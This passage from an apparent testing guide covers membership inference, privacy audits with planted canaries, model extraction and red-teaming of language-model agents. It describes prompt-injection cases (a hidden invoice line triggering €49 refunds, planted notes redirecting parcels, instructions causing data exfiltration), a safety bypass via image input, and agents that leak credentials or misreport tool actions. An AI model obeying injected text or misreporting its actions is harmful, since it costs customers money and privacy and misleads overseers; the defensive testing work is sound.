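Suppose the curves for one picture have means of 4 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives the picture a confidence of 0.98, which converts to 3.9. The ratio is about 6, so this confidence is about six times as likely if the site trained on the picture than if it did not. For an easier picture with means of 4 and 3.8, the same confidence gives a ratio of about 1, which is not evidence either way.

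Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their experiments. Training one on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, took six minutes, so training all 256 would take about 26 hours on one machine. The same shadow models can be used to test every record if each record appears in half of the training sets. An offline version of the attack trains shadow models only on data that excludes the record, then checks whether the target model's confidence on that record is unusually high. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, its true-positive rate was at most 20 percent lower than that of the full attack.

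Teams that lack the resources for this have less demanding options. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* describes an attack that works with as few as one extra model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the likelihood-ratio attack's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A team could compute that ratio after every training run and run the full attack only on models where the ratio rises.

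### Why average accuracy misleads

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Many earlier studies instead reported average accuracy on an equal mixture of members and non-members.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes any users.

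Real attacks show a similar pattern. These are results for a CIFAR-10 model:

| Attack | Average accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Earlier attack that targets only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Accuracy alone is misleading when comparing the loss threshold with the attack on unusual records. The loss threshold has the higher accuracy, but most of that came from recognising non-members. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48 percent of the time.

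False positives matter even more when members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 pictures, of which the site trained on 100. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, the likelihood-ratio attack would find about eight members and wrongly label about ten other pictures. At an FPR of 0.001 percent, where Carlini and colleagues measured a TPR of 2.2 percent, it would find about two members and probably make no mistakes. Testers need many non-members to measure rates this low, because with only 1,000, a single mistake gives an FPR of 0.1 percent.

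### Differential privacy and the audit bound

An attack measures leakage only for the records and methods that the testers try. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about a single record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that D′ contains one extra record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models:

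P(training on D′ gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D gives a model in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The standard training method, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on every update and adds random noise, which often reduces accuracy.

To turn the definition into a test, let S be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR, and the one on the right is its FPR:

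TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking the logarithm gives the audit bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a TPR of 20 percent, an FPR of 1 percent and a negligible δ, ε is at least ln(20), or about 3.0. If the team had claimed an ε of 1, either its proof or its code would be wrong.

That conclusion holds only for the true rates, which testers can only estimate from a sample. If an attack identifies one member and flags no non-members, the measured FPR is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR. Suppose the rates of 20 and 1 percent come from 100 trials with the record and 100 without it. If each limit has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the limits are 12.7 percent and just under 5.5 percent, and auditors can conclude only that ε is at least 0.8. With 1,000 trials of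 each kind, the same rates raise that lower bound to about 2.3.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also calculates the bound from the attack's "non-member" answers, using ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true-negative and false-negative rates. It then takes the larger result, which helps when an attack is better at ruling records out than at identifying members, as the loss-threshold attack was.

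It helps to check whether an audit reports an upper or lower confidence limit, because an upper limit can't disprove a privacy claim the way a lower limit can. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a framework for such audits, uses the highest upper limit on its estimates as the final "empirical epsilon", which is a cautious warning figure.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used the bound to find an error in the code for a new training method. The method's developers had claimed an ε of 0.21 on a dataset of handwritten digits. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the original data and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. Their attack classified the image as a member of the training set for 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others. Even with very strict confidence limits, this meant that ε had to be above 2.79. The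 code was adding too little noise, by a factor equal to the number of examples in each training batch.

The auditors chose the image and the loss threshold in preliminary experiments, then discarded those models and trained new ones for the final count. Had they reused the old models, they might have picked a threshold that worked only by luck. They estimate that 1,000 models, about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence. A failed attack would not have confirmed the claim, because another image might have leaked more.

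Few teams can retrain a large model 1,000 times, but a team can plant many test records in one training run and treat each record as a trial. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that such audits require far less computation but are weaker than audits with many runs, partly because the planted records interfere with each other.

### Planting marker records

A generative model may also reproduce its training data word for word. To test this without searching for real people's secrets, testers add *marker records*, or canaries, containing invented secrets to the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the method and describes its use on Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting text in emails.

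Suppose the electronics shop wants to train a support assistant on old customer emails. The testers could proceed as follows:

1. Write several thousand emails in the usual style, each with a random six-digit access code.
2. Randomly choose half to plant and keep the rest as controls.
3. Plant some emails once and others 3, 10 or 30 times, because repeated text is easier to memorise.
4. Train the model as usual, and train another without markers to see whether they affect its ordinary work.
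5. Give the model the beginning of every marker email, including the controls, and let it continue. Subtract the number of control codes it completes correctly from the number of planted ones.
6. Calculate how likely the model considers every possible code in that position, and find the rank of the true one.

Step 6 gives the *exposure* of each code, where |R| is the number of possible codes:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

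With a million possible codes, the exposure is 19.9 if the true code ranks first and about 10 if it ranks 1,000th. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses ranking as well as generated text because ranking can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never writes out the secret. A model that had learned nothing would still, by chance, give about one code in 1,000 an exposure of 10 or more, so testers should compare the planted codes with the controls as a group.

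Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ran a large version of this test. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on Enron emails containing 3,000 planted markers, and kept another 3,000 markers as controls. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each marker and checked whether it could supply the next ten.

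Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write markers at a raised temperature, which makes the text unusual but still partly coherent. Very unusual text gave the strongest membership signal, while moderately unusual text was the easiest to reconstruct. Strings of random tokens often gave a weaker membership signal than the generated text, so a test that uses only random strings may underestimate the leak.

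They also tested whether a company can avoid leaks by releasing artificial emails written by the model instead of the model itself. They trained a second model on 100,000 such emails and could still detect and partly reconstruct the original markers. The signal was much weaker than with direct access to the first model, so keeping the model private reduced the risk but did not remove it.

These experiments used many markers to get clear statistics. With ten repetitions, the markers replaced 6.4 percent of the training data, which could noticeably change a real product. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless recommend planting markers in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit measures the model that will be deployed. A company would probably plant fewer markers and accept less certain results. It should repeat the test if it moves to a larger model, because *Beyond Indistinguishability*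 (2026) found that training text tends to be easier to extract from larger models.

### The dispute over language models

Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, writes in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that training on sensitive data "appears to be fundamentally unsafe". The evidence is less clear for membership inference against large language models, and some of the best-known results came from flawed tests.

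Most outside researchers can't retrain a large language model, so they assemble test sets after its release. WikiMIA used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after the start of 2023 as non-members. One attack reached an AUC of 0.74 on it. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Duan and colleagues warned in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that such attacks might be detecting the difference in dates. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *SoK* (2024) with a classifier that counted words and never queried the language model. It scored 0.99 on WikiMIA, mainly by using the years mentioned in the text. On a set of old books that Meeus had helped assemble for an earlier study, it scored 0.89 even after they cut the first and last tenth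 of each book to remove standard notices. At least ten newly proposed attacks had relied on test sets of this kind.

This showed only that the tests could not establish whether the attacks work. For a fairer test, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of models saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the training text beforehand, so the text used before and after that point should differ only by chance. None of the six published attacks tested on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters achieved an AUC significantly above 0.5.

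Those attacks did not use shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out whether the full likelihood-ratio attack would do better. It did, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of text, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion.

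The attack was more successful when a model trained on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. This suggests that the shop has more reason to worry about training repeatedly on a few thousand customer emails than about the web text its supplier used.

The risk that an attacker can tell a text was in the training data also turned out to be different from the risk that the model reproduces it, so a team should test for both. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But even for the most exposed of these, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of getting the model to reproduce a 50-token passage.

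In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat higher success than Wang and colleagues. They ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, and two reached the best average AUC of 0.68. One of these two is among the simplest attacks, and compares the model's loss on a text with how well ordinary software can compress it. This attack averaged only 0.59 on pretraining text but did much better on carefully selected mathematics problems.

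The two studies also disagree about how to build a fair test. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared too many long word sequences with the training data. Wang and colleagues object to filtering only the non-members, because those that remain may be unusual. Shi and colleagues tried to correct for this by choosing members with similar vocabulary, and a word counter then scored 0.50. That answers much of the objection, although a word counter can miss subtler differences. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks shifted by as much as 0.42.

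A company that trains its own model can avoid most of this dispute by setting aside a random sample of its data before training. Before attacking the model, testers should still check whether a classifier that uses only word counts can tell this sample from the training data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) requires this check, with a pass mark fixed in advance. Groups from different sources failed with an AUC of about 0.95, while groups from the same source scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which is close to chance. The check is also worth requiring of published results, because *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between the two groups in most of the recent text and image test sets it examined.

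### What an attacker can copy with a given number of queries

In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model as closely as possible with a limited number of queries. The number needed depends on whether the attacker wants the model's parameters or only similar behaviour.

Parameters can be surprisingly cheap for a simple model. Logistic regression, a common choice for fraud scores, calculates its confidence p from the features x, the weights w and a constant b:

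ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

If the attacker can choose x and see the exact p, each query gives one linear equation. With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough. If the service returns only "accept" or "decline", each answer gives at most one bit, so recovering 21 parameters with ten bits of precision each would take at least 210 queries. The card thieves would find this even harder, because they cannot set or see some of the features.

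*Let Them Steal* (2026) credits Tramèr and co-authors with formalising model extraction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), they used 650 queries to recover a logistic regression model hosted by Amazon in 70 seconds.

Large neural networks have far too many parameters for this approach, but attackers have recovered parts of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and co-authors extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The final layer turns a list of h internal numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so every set of scores is a combination of the same h patterns. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can count the patterns to find h and use them to recover the layer, up to a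 change of coordinates. The attack exposes a design secret but does not produce a working copy of the model.

An attacker can try to copy a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model on them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared four such attacks on language models, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. At 2 cents a query, 10,000 queries would cost €200, plus the cost of training the copy.

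More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, one attack's copies stayed about equally capable, another's improved slightly, and two attacks' copies got worse. With two of the attacks, the copies also resembled the original much less at 10,000 queries. This gives a defender little protection, because an attacker who has collected 10,000 answers can choose to train on just 1,000 of them. Testers should try several query budgets and report the best copy obtained within each.

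Anley's list of attacks also includes making a perfect copy of a model by duplicating its file. An intruder who can download the file needs no queries, so testers should check access to the registry before they spend money on extraction.

### Measuring the copy and the alarm

To measure how closely a copy matches the original model, testers give both the same inputs, none of which were used to train the copy, and count how often the answers match. This *agreement* differs from accuracy because a faithful copy also repeats the original's mistakes. Identical wording is too strict a standard for a language model, so testers can separately measure how well the copy performs tasks and how similar its answers are to the original's.

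Agreement needs a baseline. Suppose the image site sells its classifier to other websites for a tenth of a cent per picture, and the classifier labels 10 percent of the test pictures violent. A program that always answers "acceptable" would agree with it 90 percent of the time. The testers should therefore report agreement on the violent pictures separately, and include a control model that they train on public data without querying the original. These results are invented:

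| Queries | Query cost | Agreement on all pictures | Agreement on pictures the original labels violent | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | €0 | 91% | 52% | Not tested |
| 1,000 | €1 | 93% | 64% | No alert |
| 10,000 | €10 | 96% | 81% | No alert |
| 100,000 | €100 | 98% | 90% | Alert after 38,000 queries |

The alarm works, but it goes off only after the attacker has enough answers to build the 81 percent copy. Whether that copy is good enough depends on what the attacker wants it for. If the attacker wants to practise evasion, the testers can develop altered pictures on each copy and count how many also fool the original. If the attacker wants to sell a competing service, accuracy on customers' pictures matters more than agreement with the original.

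Individual extraction queries often look like ordinary ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore approaches detection as traffic monitoring, because a signal that is weak in each query can build up over many requests. Testers should leave the monitoring on and record how many queries they send before the first alert, how long staff take to respond, and how many more answers the testers obtain in the meantime. They should also run the monitor on ordinary customers' traffic to count false alarms.

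A second run should divide the same queries among 20 accounts and spread them over several weeks, in case the monitor counts each account separately.

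## Testing applications and agents built on language models

How much harm an attack can do depends largely on the documents, tools and permissions that the owner has connected to the language model. A copy of the model does not include them, so testers have to test the whole application.

Suppose the electronics shop deploys its support assistant. The model receives standing instructions from the shop, a customer's email, help articles and old tickets found by a search program, and notes it saved from earlier conversations. It can call tools that look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds of up to €50. A filter screens incoming emails, and staff approve larger refunds.

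An application's model, instructions, documents, memory, tools, permissions and filters can each change the result of the same attack. The model might agree to refund a stranger's card, but the attack fails if the payment tool can pay only the card used for the purchase. Or the model might ignore an instruction in an email but follow the same instruction in a help article, which the filter never checks. The harm also depends on what the application is for. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, observe that the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of parts tested, and testers should record the version of each part.

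### From possible harms to planted markers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, advise testers to start with the harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Together with guidance from OWASP, this suggests the following order of work:

1. *List what the application can do and which results would be harmful.* The model's own abilities matter too. If a small model can't read a certain encoding, there is little point in testing it with encoded instructions.
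2. *Trace untrusted text to each privileged action.* A privileged action is one that the attacker could not take directly, such as issuing a refund. For each one, list everything the model might read beforehand that an outsider can influence, including retrieved documents, tool results, saved notes and messages from other agents.
3. *Run the normal case*, as the testers of the security-operations assistant did.
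4. *Plant harmless markers* by the route an outsider would use. A marker is a request or a piece of invented data whose effect testers can recognise and undo.
5. *Repeat each test* with the production settings and count the successes. Test long conversations separately from single messages, because a restriction that holds in the first message may fail by the tenth.
6. *Inspect the tool logs and the affected systems*, as well as the assistant's replies.

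For the support assistant, the first four steps might produce this plan:

| Harm | Untrusted text the assistant reads | Marker | Where testers look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund that nobody is owed | Customer's email and attachments | One-cent refund to a test account | Payment records |
| A customer's details sent to a stranger | Old tickets, suppliers' product pages | Invented phone number in a test customer's file | Outgoing emails and web requests |
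| A parcel sent to the wrong address | Notes saved from an earlier conversation | Test order redirected to the shop's own warehouse | Order database |
| A large refund approved by mistake | The summary that staff see before approving | Refund on a test order | Approval records |

The safest assumption in step 2 is that the model itself offers no protection. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise expecting that a model may produce any output when given untrusted text, and may disclose any private information it is given. The plan then shows which harms only permissions, filters or staff can prevent. If the application is designed to separate instructions from data, testers should also check that it labels data correctly and enforces its policy.

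An attack through retrieved documents can fail at several stages, so each stage needs its own test. The testers submit a document containing a marker through an ordinary channel, such as a ticket attachment. They then check whether it entered the search index, whether a realistic question retrieves it, and whether the assistant follows its instructions. If the search returns the document in 20 of 100 runs and the assistant follows the instructions in 10 of those, the attack succeeds in 10 percent of all runs but in half of the runs where the document is retrieved. An attacker who makes the document rank higher in the search could therefore succeed much more often than 10 percent of the time.

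The search program also needs its own permission test. OWASP recommends querying it directly with different users' credentials. The program fails if it returns one customer's tickets in response to another customer's query, even if the model leaves them out of its answer. Testers should also delete a document and confirm that it disappears from the index and from any stored search results.

Tool logs matter because the assistant's reply may not match what it did. It might apologise for being unable to help after issuing a refund, or announce a refund that never happened. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to leak credentials mentioned only their legitimate work. OWASP considers checking downstream systems for such effects more effective than scanning the model's output. It also advises testers to verify that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs. Software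 outside the agent's control should therefore write them.

Staff who approve actions are part of the application too. OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or a long series of requests leads them to approve something they would normally refuse. If the rules of engagement allow it, the shop could mix a few test refunds into an ordinary day's requests and count how many of them staff approve.

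### What Microsoft's red team reports

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe findings by five main elements: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the technique, the weakness that made the attack possible, and its impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who gets a harmful answer by accident, although Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not count that failure as a penetration.

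Two of their case studies show why testers need to examine both the model and the software around it:

| Part of the scheme | Video-processing application | Model that reads pictures and text |
|---|---|---|
| System | A generative AI application that accepts users' videos | The model alone |
| Actor | Hostile user | Hostile user |
| Technique | Upload a specially made video file | Make the request through the image input instead of the text input |
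| Weakness | An outdated video component | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | Possible access to internal resources and higher privileges | Content that could help with illegal activities |

In the first case, the outdated component could make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. This kind of flaw is well known in web software and has nothing to do with how a model learns. The product's engineers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. A tester who only typed prompts would have missed the flaw, and the literature review by Sinha and colleagues suggests that such omissions are common.

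In the second case, the model usually refused dangerous requests typed as text but often complied when they came through the image input. A software update can't fix this, but the developers could train the model further or check images before they reach it. The testers would then have to repeat the attack with new examples, because either change might work only on the ones they had already tried.

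Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access that gradient-based attacks usually need, and real applications have other weaknesses that attackers can combine. In one operation, the testers first got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions. They then planted manually written instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and the script copied out private data.

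Microsoft's report describes the company's own work, and Microsoft chose which cases to publish. It doesn't compare success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks. Some of the outside support comes from phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, but their sample left out any page that had fooled the detector completely. Testers who try simple attacks first and stop when one works will also report mostly simple successes. The report is a good reason to begin with simple attacks, but it can't show that a system that resists them is safe from a more determined attacker.

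### People, scripts and models as testers

A human tester can notice that the support assistant treats suppliers' pages as more trustworthy than emails, and design an attack that exploits this. A scripted scanner sends a prepared set of prompts and checks each response. In model-driven testing, another language model writes the attacks, reads the responses and tries again.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
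|---|---|---|
| Manual | Finding new attacks, combining weaknesses, judging specialised harms | Slow, and hard to repeat exactly |
| Scripted | Repeating known attacks after every change | General prompts may not fit the application |
| Model-driven | Adapting attacks to each tool and to earlier failures | Results depend on the attacking model and on how it judges success |

Prepared sets of prompts tend to be general because of how people make them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate these sets. They concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a general set might contain hundreds of requests for dangerous information but no request for a refund on another person's order.

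A good result on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who can change them. Work from 2025 and 2026, such as *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that defences that had done well on fixed tests often failed against adaptive attackers.

Two free tools, garak and PyRIT, cover much of this work. NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0. A *probe* sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a *detector* checks the responses for that failure. Garak can test anything from a bare model to a full application with its filters and tools, and it logs successful attacks separately. By default it collects five responses to each prompt, which would usually miss an attack that works 5 percent of the time, so a team should raise this number for the harms it cares about most.

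Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual testing, and a Python framework for building custom attacks. It can control a browser to test a complete application through the application's web interface. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, each scenario the scanner runs packages attack strategies, data and scoring together.

Garak and PyRIT now overlap a good deal, since both offer scripted and adaptive attacks. A team that wants a broad first scan with little preparation could start with garak. PyRIT is probably the better choice if people will explore the application by hand and then automate what they find. Neither tool includes the shop's refund rules, so the team has to write tests for those itself.

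According to garak's documentation, its Agent Breaker probe uses an attacking model to study each of an agent's tools, write an attack for it and revise the attack after each failure, with up to five attempts per tool by default. The probe stops at the first success, so it can find a weakness but doesn't measure how often the attack works. It judges success by talking to the agent, so an agent that falsely claims to have sent an email could produce a false success. Testers should check every result against the tool logs. Garak leaves the probe out of a normal scan, so testers also have to switch it on.

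### How an automated judge miscounts

Testers can check the payment records to see whether a one-cent refund was made, but many other results need interpretation, such as whether an answer contains useful help with a crime. For these, scanners use an automated judge, which may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

Judges produce both false positives and false negatives. Song (2026) reports in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT's model judges sometimes marked off-topic or harmless answers as harmful because they sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite language. A judge that only looks for refusals counts a useless joke as a successful attack if the answer contains no apology.

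Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured the effect by giving eight judges the same responses from two older open models. For one attack, the success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. Two of the judges even pointed to opposite conclusions about which model was weaker:

| Who judged the responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
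| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly those that produced fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, nearly all of them refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Both counts are measured against one researcher's labels, which may contain errors.

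Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of success. One judge may count an answer as a success if the model did what was requested, and another if the answer could cause harm. Unworkable instructions for a weapon meet only the first definition. The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 percent if only 5s did.

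The scanner garak has had the same problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared the default detectors in version 0.13.2 with a language model acting as judge. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses. In those categories, the default detectors were right 72 percent of the time and the model judge 89 percent. Using the model judge for all 22 added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

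These accuracy figures rely on reference labels from a third language model, which matched a person's labels on 93 percent of 200 responses. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, the comparison favours the model judge. The default detectors still did better in four categories, so a team should choose a judge for each kind of attack. The scanner has changed since that version. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project now scores detectors against labelled responses, though the project has not yet scored every detector.

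Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the formula, where α is the true success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in recognising successes:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. But the measured success rate is 46 percent on the first system and 60 percent on the second, because the judge has a true positive rate of 76 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent on the first, and rates of 90 and 30 percent on the second. Testers therefore need to measure how often the judge misses successful attacks and how often it counts failed ones as successes, separately for each system they compare.

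Even with a perfect judge, comparisons between attacks can mislead. The same paper discusses a study that reported 89 percent success for its own attack and 31 percent for an older one. The new attack succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one had a single response. If each response has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 percent of the time.

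### Checking the judge against human labels

The team should write down what counts as success before anyone labels a response. The labellers should work without seeing the judge's answers. At least two people should label each response, because their disagreements may reveal that the definition is unclear. Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT distinguishes agreement among the labellers, agreement among repeated runs of the judge, and agreement between the judge and the labellers. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0.8 or more is strong and less than 0.6 is weak. If the labellers agree only weakly with each other, their labels are a poor standard for evaluating the judge.

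The labellers also need to know the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and relied on specialists in those fields. Wan and colleagues add that an annotator who can't check a claim may accept an invented claim as plausible.

When successes are rare, a small random sample may contain hardly any. It is better to sample the responses that the judge flagged separately from those it did not. Suppose the shop's testers make 10,000 attempts and the judge flags 600, a success rate of 6 percent:

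- People check 200 of the flagged responses and find 120 real successes. At that rate, about 360 of the 600 are real.
- They check 400 of the 9,400 others and find four successes. At that rate, the judge missed about 94.

The corrected total is about 454 successes, or 4.5 percent, and the judge flagged roughly 79 percent of them. The number it missed is uncertain, because finding four successes in 400 unflagged responses is compatible with anything from about 25 to 240 missed successes overall. If that range could change their decision, the testers should label more of the unflagged responses.

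Labelling the responses on which judges disagree is another efficient way to find errors. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes the annotator found. A few of the agreed responses need checking too, because even unanimous judges can differ from a person. All eight judged the same ten responses successful, but the annotator disagreed on at least one of them.

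The check is valid only for the judge tested. Song points out that a judge's behaviour depends on its instructions, scoring rules, underlying model and temperature. PyRIT therefore stores accuracy results under an identifier calculated from these settings. A team that changes any of them should rerun the judge on the labelled responses, and add new examples when the application starts producing answers unlike the old ones.

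## Reporting, repairing and deciding whether to release

Once the testers have corrected their counts for the judge's mistakes, engineers need to know what to repair, and whoever approves the release needs to know how much risk will remain. Both depend on the testers to document each finding well.

### The evidence record

Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject findings such as "the model was fooled" as too vague. A reader can't tell from those words who could cause the failure, how often it happens or what harm follows. They propose a minimum record of nine elements that connect the attacker's action to the violated objective. The electronics shop's testers might fill it in like this, with invented figures, after finding that the support assistant pays refunds it shouldn't:

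| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with one past order and no access to the shop's systems |
| Operational objective | The assistant refunds only goods that have come back to the warehouse |
| Influence surface | Text in email attachments, which the filter doesn't read |
| Adversarial scenario | The customer asks about a delivery and attaches an invoice with a hidden line stating that the return has arrived |
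| Induced behaviour | The assistant calls the refund tool for €49 |
| Objective violation | The customer keeps both the goods and the money, and staff see only refunds above €50 |
| Reproducibility | 34 refunds in 200 runs with the hidden line, none in 200 runs without it, with the model version, settings and tool logs attached |
| Operational impact | A loss of up to €49 for each success, at the cost of one email |
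| Remediation | Make the refund tool check the warehouse's records, and make the filter read attachments |

An engineer can repeat this attack and see where to stop it. The statement "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" is true of almost any assistant and gives no reason to repair this one first. If staff had approved the refund, the record would also need to describe what the assistant showed them and how that affected their decision.

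Allahbakhsh and colleagues call a finding like this one a confirmed penetration. When every attack fails, they recommend reporting "no observed penetration" under the tested threat model. That result applies only to the scenarios tried, and how reassuring it is depends on the number of trials.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the testers try to make the assistant reveal another customer's address, and all 100 attempts fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

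(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, p is about 3 percent. 3/n approximates p well, so after 300 trials without a success the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, and after 3,000 about 0.1 percent.

An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. A patient attacker could therefore rely on this attack, yet a test of 100 attempts would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it.

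The shop can also start from the risk it will tolerate and calculate how many trials it needs. If an attacker can make 500 attempts and the shop accepts at most a 10 percent chance that any of them succeeds, the success rate has to be below about 0.02 percent. To show that it is, the testers need roughly 14,200 trials without a success, which cost €7,100 at 50 cents each. Limiting attempts reduces both the risk and the cost of measuring it. If the shop can reliably stop each attacker after 20 attempts, the rate only has to be below about 0.5 percent, and 569 trials without a success are enough, at a cost of less than €300.

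All these figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. This assumption can fail in several ways:

- *The trials repeat each other.* Testers might run ten planted texts ten times each. If every text either always works or never does, they have only ten observations, and the upper limit is 26 percent instead of 3.
- *The average hides a weak spot.* A 1 percent rate may come from one kind of order in 100 for which the attack always works. An attacker who keeps trying another kind will fail 500 times, while one who finds the weak spot will succeed every time.
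- *People react.* Attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances, and defenders block suspicious accounts, which lowers them.
- *Testers pick the winner.* If 300 texts all work 5 percent of the time and the testers run each one 20 times, the best text will usually succeed four or five times. Its apparent rate of 20 to 25 percent is luck, so testers should measure promising attacks again in new trials.

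Testers should therefore report how many different attacks they tried as well as the total number of runs.

### Ranking the findings

Allahbakhsh and colleagues base severity on both probability and consequence. A wrong but harmless output is low severity, a misleading output with reversible effects is medium, and an unauthorised action or material harm is high. Several findings may end up in the top group, so the team also has to compare findings within it. These are invented findings for the shop's assistant, in a sensible order of repair:

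| Finding | Success rate per attempt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An old ticket makes the assistant send a customer's address to a stranger | 0.5% | Possible danger to the customer, and no way to undo it |
| A hidden line in an invoice triggers a refund | 17% | A loss of €49 |
| A planted note redirects a parcel | 40% | A loss of €200, but warehouse staff catch 19 in 20 |
| A customer gets the assistant to write a rude poem | 60% | Embarrassment |

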